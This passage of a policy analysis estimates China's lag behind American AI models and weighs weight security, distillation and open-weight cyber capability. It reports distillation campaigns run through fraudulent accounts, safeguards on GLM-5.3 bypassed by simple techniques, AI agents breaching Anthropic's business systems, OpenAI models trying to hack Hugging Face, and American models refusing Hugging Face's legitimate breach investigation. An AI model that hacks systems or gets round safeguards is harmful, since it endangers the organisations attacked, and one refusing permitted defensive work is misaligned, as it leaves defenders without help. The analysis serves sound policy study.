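The measured lag also depends on which date is used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on October 23 and promised the weights for November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on Raschka's scale on September 1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot announced it, 64 when the weights came out and 93 by early December.

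The announcement date is better for judging what China can build, while the date the weights are released shows when a criminal group could download the model. Using either date captures the lag at its smallest, since it grows every day until the next good Chinese release. Epoch AI's daily averages include the days between releases, so they are more useful for estimating what a thief would gain at any given time.

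### Internal models

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they can miss stronger models that labs have not yet released. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, the first writer put the gap at under two months, noting that Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply put the true gap at about six months, pointing out that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished Kimi K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it.

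scaling01 has more exact dates. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, and Anthropic launched it on April 7 as part of a special project. The general public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. That is three and a half months after the staff did, which is close to the four months assumed earlier for the American unreleased lead.

If Chinese labs release their models within two weeks of finishing them, as the reply supposed, their internal models are half a month ahead of their released ones, rather than the assumed two months. The difference between the American and Chinese leads would then be three months instead of two, and each theft of an internal model would gain China one more month than the earlier table shows. This estimate rests on one American model and a guess about one Chinese model. It is also unclear whether the version Anthropic's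 staff had in February was the one the company later tested and described.

### How long matching today's best model will take

The usual measure of China's lag is how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese models have now. A government deciding how well to guard a new model needs a forecast of how long China will take to match it. The two figures would be the same if both countries advanced at the same steady pace, but the forecast is longer when an American developer makes an unusually big jump.

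Mythos Preview was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161 and, by extending the Chinese trend, projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the April launch. Moonshot alone, which was improving faster than Chinese labs as a whole, would have taken 8.6 months. Both figures are well above the five months by which Kimi K3 trailed when scaling01 wrote.

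Judging by Raschka's numbers, the forecast looks too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index. No closed model before Fable 5.1 had scored that high, so K3.1 Pro must have beaten Fable 5. Moonshot unveiled it six and a half months after the launch of Mythos Preview and four and a half months after that of Fable 5. But the forecast was for a different index, and Chinese models tend to look closer to the frontier on the Progress Index.

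Epoch AI's scores also show how long Chinese labs took to match past American models. The table uses the scores from September 1 and omits records that only slightly beat the previous one.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
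| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | More than 5 |

These times are longer than the lags on release day, and they fit the months-gained formula better because its public gap also starts from an American release. The individual figures are rough, because a small error in a score can change which Chinese model counts as the match.

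### Whether the gap is narrowing

On this measure, Chinese labs have been catching up faster since spring 2025, when o3 opened a lead that took them more than nine months to close. Over the longer term, the lag has not fallen steadily. Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, in just over four months. The lag then grew again before shrinking in 2026.

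In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think it is normal for a leading lab to jump ahead with a new approach and for the others then to work out what it did. They divide language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. The time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved with each new era.

That finding is evidence of faster imitation, but the target is easy because closed labs have usually improved on the first closed model of an era by the time an open model matches it. The same writers object to tracking all three eras on one scale, because people design each benchmark to distinguish between the models of its own time. The objection is fair when comparing o1 with GPT-4 on the ECI, but weaker when comparing models released a year apart.

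The gap in capability has grown. In May 2024 the best American model was 3 ECI points ahead of DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of it. The lag in months fell over the same period because American models began improving faster, going from about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived to 14 afterward. Mowshowitz likewise writes of Kimi K3 that China is fewer months behind than it used to be, but that each month now brings more progress.

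A narrowing of the gap between Chinese and American models over a few weeks means very little. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two months in which American companies released one flagship after another while Chinese labs mostly released smaller, cheaper models. Many people concluded that China had fallen behind again. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models on its Intelligence Index to shrink from 12 points to 3.

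Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the same model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Artificial Analysis revises the tests in this index between versions, which may explain part of the change, but newer American models had also come out.

Long-run projections also differ by index. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

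### What range to use

A reasonable estimate is that Chinese labs take three to eight months to match a released American model, with six as the central guess. Raschka's recent figures support the low end. CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro and the time Chinese labs took to match GPT-5 support the high end. The last three times Chinese models caught up with American ones on the ECI, it took them between five and seven months. Nothing published in 2026 supports a lag of 18 months, and lags of a few weeks appear only around the release of a strong Chinese model and on tests that suit it.

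Under the earlier assumptions about unreleased leads and the time needed to start using a stolen model, if the public gap is six months, stealing an internal model as soon as it exists would gain China seven months. At METR's estimated pace, the length of the tasks AI can do grows almost fourfold in that time. Security measures that slowed American research by 10 percent for a year would be worth the delay if they lowered the risk of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points. For an unusually large jump like Mythos Preview, it makes sense to consider a public gap of 11 months as well. The theft would then gain China a year, and the security measures would only have to lower the risk by 10 points.

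## How American capability reaches Chinese labs

Chinese labs could stay about six months behind by developing good models themselves or by borrowing from American ones. They probably do both. The mix matters for security because American companies can't stop progress that China makes on its own, but someone might be able to close the routes that borrowing depends on. American capability can reach a Chinese lab through a model's outputs, knowledge of how to train models, or a copy of the weights. There is plenty of public evidence that Chinese labs use American outputs, some evidence of stolen knowledge, and none that a state has stolen frontier weights.

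### What American developers allege

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs allegedly used resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

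In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign to illicitly extract Claude's capabilities, using almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
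| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Worked solutions like these are valuable training data because they teach a model the method as well as the answer.

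Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, tips from other companies. Some of the metadata pointed to specific DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

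The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese firms, as Toner told the Senate.

None of the three Chinese labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

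### What the US government alleges

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns," mostly from China, to copy American frontier models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said the campaigns used proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander," according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

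On July 22, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reported that China rejected the charge and said its AI industry had progressed independently.

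Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless."

Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot may have had about five weeks to train on its answers. That is too short to build a model of 2.8 trillion weights around them, though a lab might add some in the last rounds of training. Moonshot could more easily have learned from older American models.

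The NSA, CISA and FBI made the government's most detailed accusations in their advisory of September 8. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models. The agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

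Token counts can show that a lab collected a lot of data, but not how much better its models became. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies described a DeepSeek campaign that fed the training of V3 and R1, and listed GPT-5 among its targets. But OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them.

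The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote the November report that attributed much of China's apparent progress to extraction. They also wrote that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Over seven months, the committees had received classified briefings and requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

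The three companies probably know a good deal about using Chinese models but little about how Chinese labs train them. The committees also drew on the September advisory. Unless the classified material contains more, the committees' finding adds little independent evidence on how much distillation contributes.

### Traces of American models in Chinese ones

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looked for evidence of distillation by trying to trick models into misidentifying themselves. Academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

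The test can't show whether a lab deliberately collected those outputs, because a model could also learn to call itself Claude from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. The researchers also found no significant difference between R1 and V3. If DeepSeek used American outputs to turn V3 into a reasoning model, this test did not detect it.

A different kind of clue comes from a statistical method that checks whether one model's outputs look unusually familiar to another model, using an older relative of the second model for comparison. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) applied the method to R1 and ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the list of possible teachers. The researchers say only that these models may have been teachers.

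The same method suggested that Alibaba may have trained the later QwQ-32B on R1's outputs. Chinese labs can therefore pass capabilities to each other, including any they first got from American models. Cutting off their access to Claude or GPT would not remove capabilities that have already spread among them.

### How much distillation helps

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington want to believe. He attributes R1's advance mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own "agent swarms," groups of AI agents that work on a task together. He thinks ending distillation would slow China's progress without stopping it.

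DeepSeek's own experiment supports him on R1, since R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics by training on answers it had generated itself. But R1-Zero started from V3-Base, whose training text may have included outputs from American models, so DeepSeek could have made the new advance itself and still relied partly on American models for the base.

Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do. A lab usually trains a base model, shows it examples of good answers, and then has it practice through reinforcement learning. Outputs from American models are most useful as examples. They can't replace the practice, because the model has to learn from its own attempts.

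Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, expects distillation to matter less as practice accounts for more of a model's final performance. He writes in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a lab may do just as well with a smaller one. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert also estimates how much training data Anthropic's February figures represent. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to matter, since Olmo 3 used a 20-billion-token dataset for the comparable stage of training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

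That may be too dismissive, because even a small collection could be useful if DeepSeek chose it well. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that developers can distill R1 into another model with about 4 billion. However, some of DeepSeek's requests were about grading and censorship.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the most useful attempt to measure the overall benefit. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a gap that large, and looked at three kinds of evidence:

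- After training on R1's outputs, Qwen2.5 models reached scores on hard science questions that would otherwise have taken several times as much computing in the initial training. On a mathematics test the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit.
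- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The benefit shrinks when the student model is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science questions, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

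A rough calculation converts this saving into months. According to RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, and growth in computing power contributes as much to progress as better methods do, a twofold saving is worth about four months. The table adds the months saved to today's public gap of about six months and keeps the earlier assumptions about unreleased models and the time a thief needs.

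| Computing saved by distillation | Progress it is worth | Public gap without it | Months gained by stealing an internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 6 months | 7 |
| Twofold | 4 months | 10 months | 11 |
| Threefold | About 6 months | About 12 months | About 13 |
| Sixfold | About 10 months | About 16 months | About 17 |

These figures probably overstate what the United States would gain by ending distillation. They are based on the assumptions that distillation helps equally with everything a model does and that Chinese labs would have no substitute for it. But the labs could generate data with their own models and each other's, or pay people to write it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts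 that losing distillation would greatly hamper Chinese labs, though he thinks frontier outputs are an excellent way to start a model on reasoning.

Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one, and notes that public information doesn't show how large its role is. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explain much of Kimi's success. All three could be right, since distillation can contribute significantly without being the main factor. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is stronger than the public evidence supports.

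### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't lock up an algorithmic insight that way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an employee from describing one over dinner.

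The experts RAND consulted thought that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were both highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even a loyal employee can give away a secret in a conference talk or casual conversation.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, or limiting the information any one person or system can access. At the two highest levels, a company might need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to interfere with daily work more than weight security does. Researchers who can't discuss their results may also miss ideas that would have come from combining them.

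Rivals can often work out an insight without stealing it. Once they know that something works, they have a better idea of where to put their effort. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months.

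But copying ideas doesn't remove the need for research. MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they have a lot to work out for themselves. American labs also get ideas from what Chinese developers publish.

Toner described several thefts in her testimony. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned the company's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Much of that data could probably help train advanced models.

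Toner lists thefts of methods, chip secrets and data, but none of model weights. She also doesn't identify the OpenAI or Mercor hackers as Chinese.

### No publicly known theft of frontier weights

Two incidents in October 2026 drew attention to the companies' security, but neither is known to have exposed weights or involved a foreign state. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recording device would be better suited to stealing plans and insights than to stealing model weights, which fill a file of several terabytes.

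The other incident was an intrusion at Anthropic. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. Still, some algorithmic insights are kept in internal messages, so an intruder can get close to valuable knowledge without access to the weights.

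No public record shows a state stealing frontier weights. The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that the accused companies did not have the models they were copying. Alibaba would have had little reason to put 28.8 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts if it could run Claude on its own computers. But a Chinese intelligence agency could hold stolen weights without sharing them with commercial labs. A lab could also follow the "take and transfer" strategy that IAPS described and release only models distilled from the stolen one.

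### How stolen weights would widen the other routes

If Chinese labs get part of their progress from American models, a small gap doesn't prove that China would have matched those models anyway. American efforts to keep capabilities from Chinese labs would still have some value. By the rough calculation above, a successful crackdown on distillation might widen the gap from six months to ten or more, which would make American weights more worth guarding.

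Securing model weights doesn't block the routes that Chinese labs are known to use. A company can reach SL5 and still sell model outputs to a reseller with 20,000 fake accounts, or lose a researcher who remembers how its last model was trained. Sanctions and account checks may do more to slow the collection of outputs than better server security.

Weight security does keep both of those routes from getting wider. A customer sees only the text a model produces. Someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which allows a more exact form of distillation, and can read reasoning that the developer hides. The developer can't see a thief's queries or cut off the thief's access. RAND adds that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Stealing weights adds the most access when the model is internal, because outsiders can't query it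 at all.

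## What secured weights still prevent once comparable models are public

The amount of misuse that securing American weights can prevent depends on which dangerous abilities downloadable models still lack. The best evidence is on hacking, because government testers in Britain and the United States have given the same tasks to Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models.

### How far open models trail at hacking

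To break into an organization, a hacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that makes an attack possible), build an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and then move from one computer to the next. A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at another.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst with little security training and the hardest to someone with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI (2026) also found the two models comparable, using its own tests.

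AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps on about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because AISI has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble following a long plan.

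The Chinese models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers who have to wait for an open model can therefore afford many more attempts once it is released.

Later that month, UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

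| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the single success suggests a danger to small, poorly protected companies more than to banks.

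The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Paying customers can't do that, but stolen weights would come without those safeguards, so the right-hand column is a good guide to what someone could have gained in July by stealing American weights instead of downloading Kimi K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at programming. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a lab that trained its model on Claude's answers would have collected very few about exploits. If so, those filters slowed the spread of hacking skill as well as preventing direct misuse. But a lab can also teach a model to hack without using answers from another lab's model, as Z.AI soon did.

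### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off the market. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company instead offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the model was a major advance in building exploits. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months could not be used to predict whether open models would match that advance.

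Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.AI considered the model dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis published on September 29, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. CAISI had already assessed the model on September 17. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China cited both findings in their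 November report, noting that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

The committees emphasized that Mythos Preview had been "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier" and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is only slightly less than six, and an independent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. It is more striking that a Chinese lab came close to matching an unusually large American advance in about the usual time. scaling01 had projected that catching up in overall capability would take 11 months.

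GLM-5.3 is probably not as good as Mythos Preview, however. Z.AI compared its model with Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations, and Baptista and Chen reported the results for Reuters:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws in code (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
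| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Given four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview at hacking, so most of this gap in building exploits probably exists between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview too. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

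Anthropic's comparison is fair if it means that both models can build complete exploits by themselves. But an attacker would still gain from stealing Mythos 5, which completes nearly twice as many attack-building tasks in six hours as the best model available for download in August.

### What the five months bought

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on a Friday in August and promised to release the weights two weeks later, so they were due between August 21 and September 11, about four and a half to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, so the company had to keep that model's weights safe for about six months. Anthropic began selling a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, in June, but its filters route hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

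The head start was shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that by June, just over two months after the announcement, GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted vulnerability detection.

Defenders used the time to look for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, and attackers can find the same ones as soon as an open model catches up, the share that defenders fix in time is:

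**Share fixed in time = (head start − time to fix and install) ÷ head start**

| Head start | If fixing and installing takes 1 month | If it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 90% | 70% |
| 7 months | 86% | 57% |
| 5 months | 80% | 40% |
| 4 months | 75% | 25% |
| 2 months | 50% | None |

A shorter head start does the most harm to organizations that update slowly. If it falls from ten months to four, a company that needs one month per fix still fixes 75 percent of the flaws in time. For a hospital that needs three months per fix, the share fixed in time drops from 70 percent to 25 percent.

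Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks that worked against six recent Firefox releases and could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page. Publishing fixes was safer before attackers could download such a model, which is another reason to use a head start quickly.

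Some of the 10,000 flaws would have been found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without advanced models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents were beating Mythos on several tests. But attackers could have found many of those bugs too, and defenders still benefited from finding them sooner.

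Because of the delay, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales before it had a version with safeguards, and defenders outside Project Glasswing had to wait or use weaker tools. Even if only a few thousand of the flaws were new and serious, fixing them before attackers had the same help seems worth two months of lost sales. The case would be much weaker if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

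Weight security was necessary for this, though nobody has shown that it stopped an actual theft. If someone had stolen the model on February 24 and taken a month to get it running, attackers would have been using it two weeks before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. SL3 may have been enough against criminal gangs, and the leading companies are at or below that level. States are harder to defend against, and they might use stolen weights for their own hacking or let the weights reach other groups.

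### Open models in attack and defense

Attackers are already using open models weaker than GLM-5.3. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In August, Axios described an automated attack on Taiwan's government, which the security firm Dream attributed to open-source AI agents. Securing the weights of Claude or GPT would not have stopped the attack on Taiwan or kept the tool from the attacker in South Korea.

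Defenders benefit from open models too. In July, OpenAI models tried to hack into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the breach, but the leading American models declined because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that has stopped one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organization, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang, he says, can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

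The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models. It is a weaker argument against securing weights, because the obstacle was a refusal, and the American companies could have helped without sharing their weights. Z.AI's model was also several months behind the frontier, so Hugging Face did not need the most dangerous model available. But open models have an advantage in an emergency, because their users don't need permission.

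Z.AI also uses its models for defense. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. The company also offered to scan projects for their maintainers. Z.AI ran the models itself, so this work did not require publishing the weights. Publishing them lets far more defenders scan for vulnerabilities, but it also lets attackers search for them in unpatched projects.

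### Biology

There is much less evidence on whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But a model can answer a sensitive question without having enough knowledge to be dangerous.

The most capable American models are a greater concern. When Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risks, it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model for such attacks. Significant help for people at that level is the lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company can't be certain whether the model has crossed it.

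Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. If open models trailed in biology by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in hacking, an open model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and the lag in biology could be much longer or shorter. Laboratory work requires materials, equipment and practical skill that no model supplies.

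A delay of a few months may achieve less in biology than in software, because five months is long enough to find and fix thousands of software flaws but usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. The possible harm in biology is much greater, though, so securing the weights of a model that can help with biological weapons makes sense even if the security holds for only a few months after an open model catches up at hacking.

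### Whether China will keep publishing

All these delays end when someone publishes a comparable model, and lately that has usually been a Chinese lab. But on July 8, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as banning public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

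Nine days later, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both open source and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's remarks as a commitment to open weights.

China has good reasons to keep publishing. Webster notes that open models spread Chinese technology around the world, attract investors and talent to startups, and put pressure on the prices American companies charge. They also suit a country short of chips, since a lab that publishes its weights doesn't have to run the model for every user.

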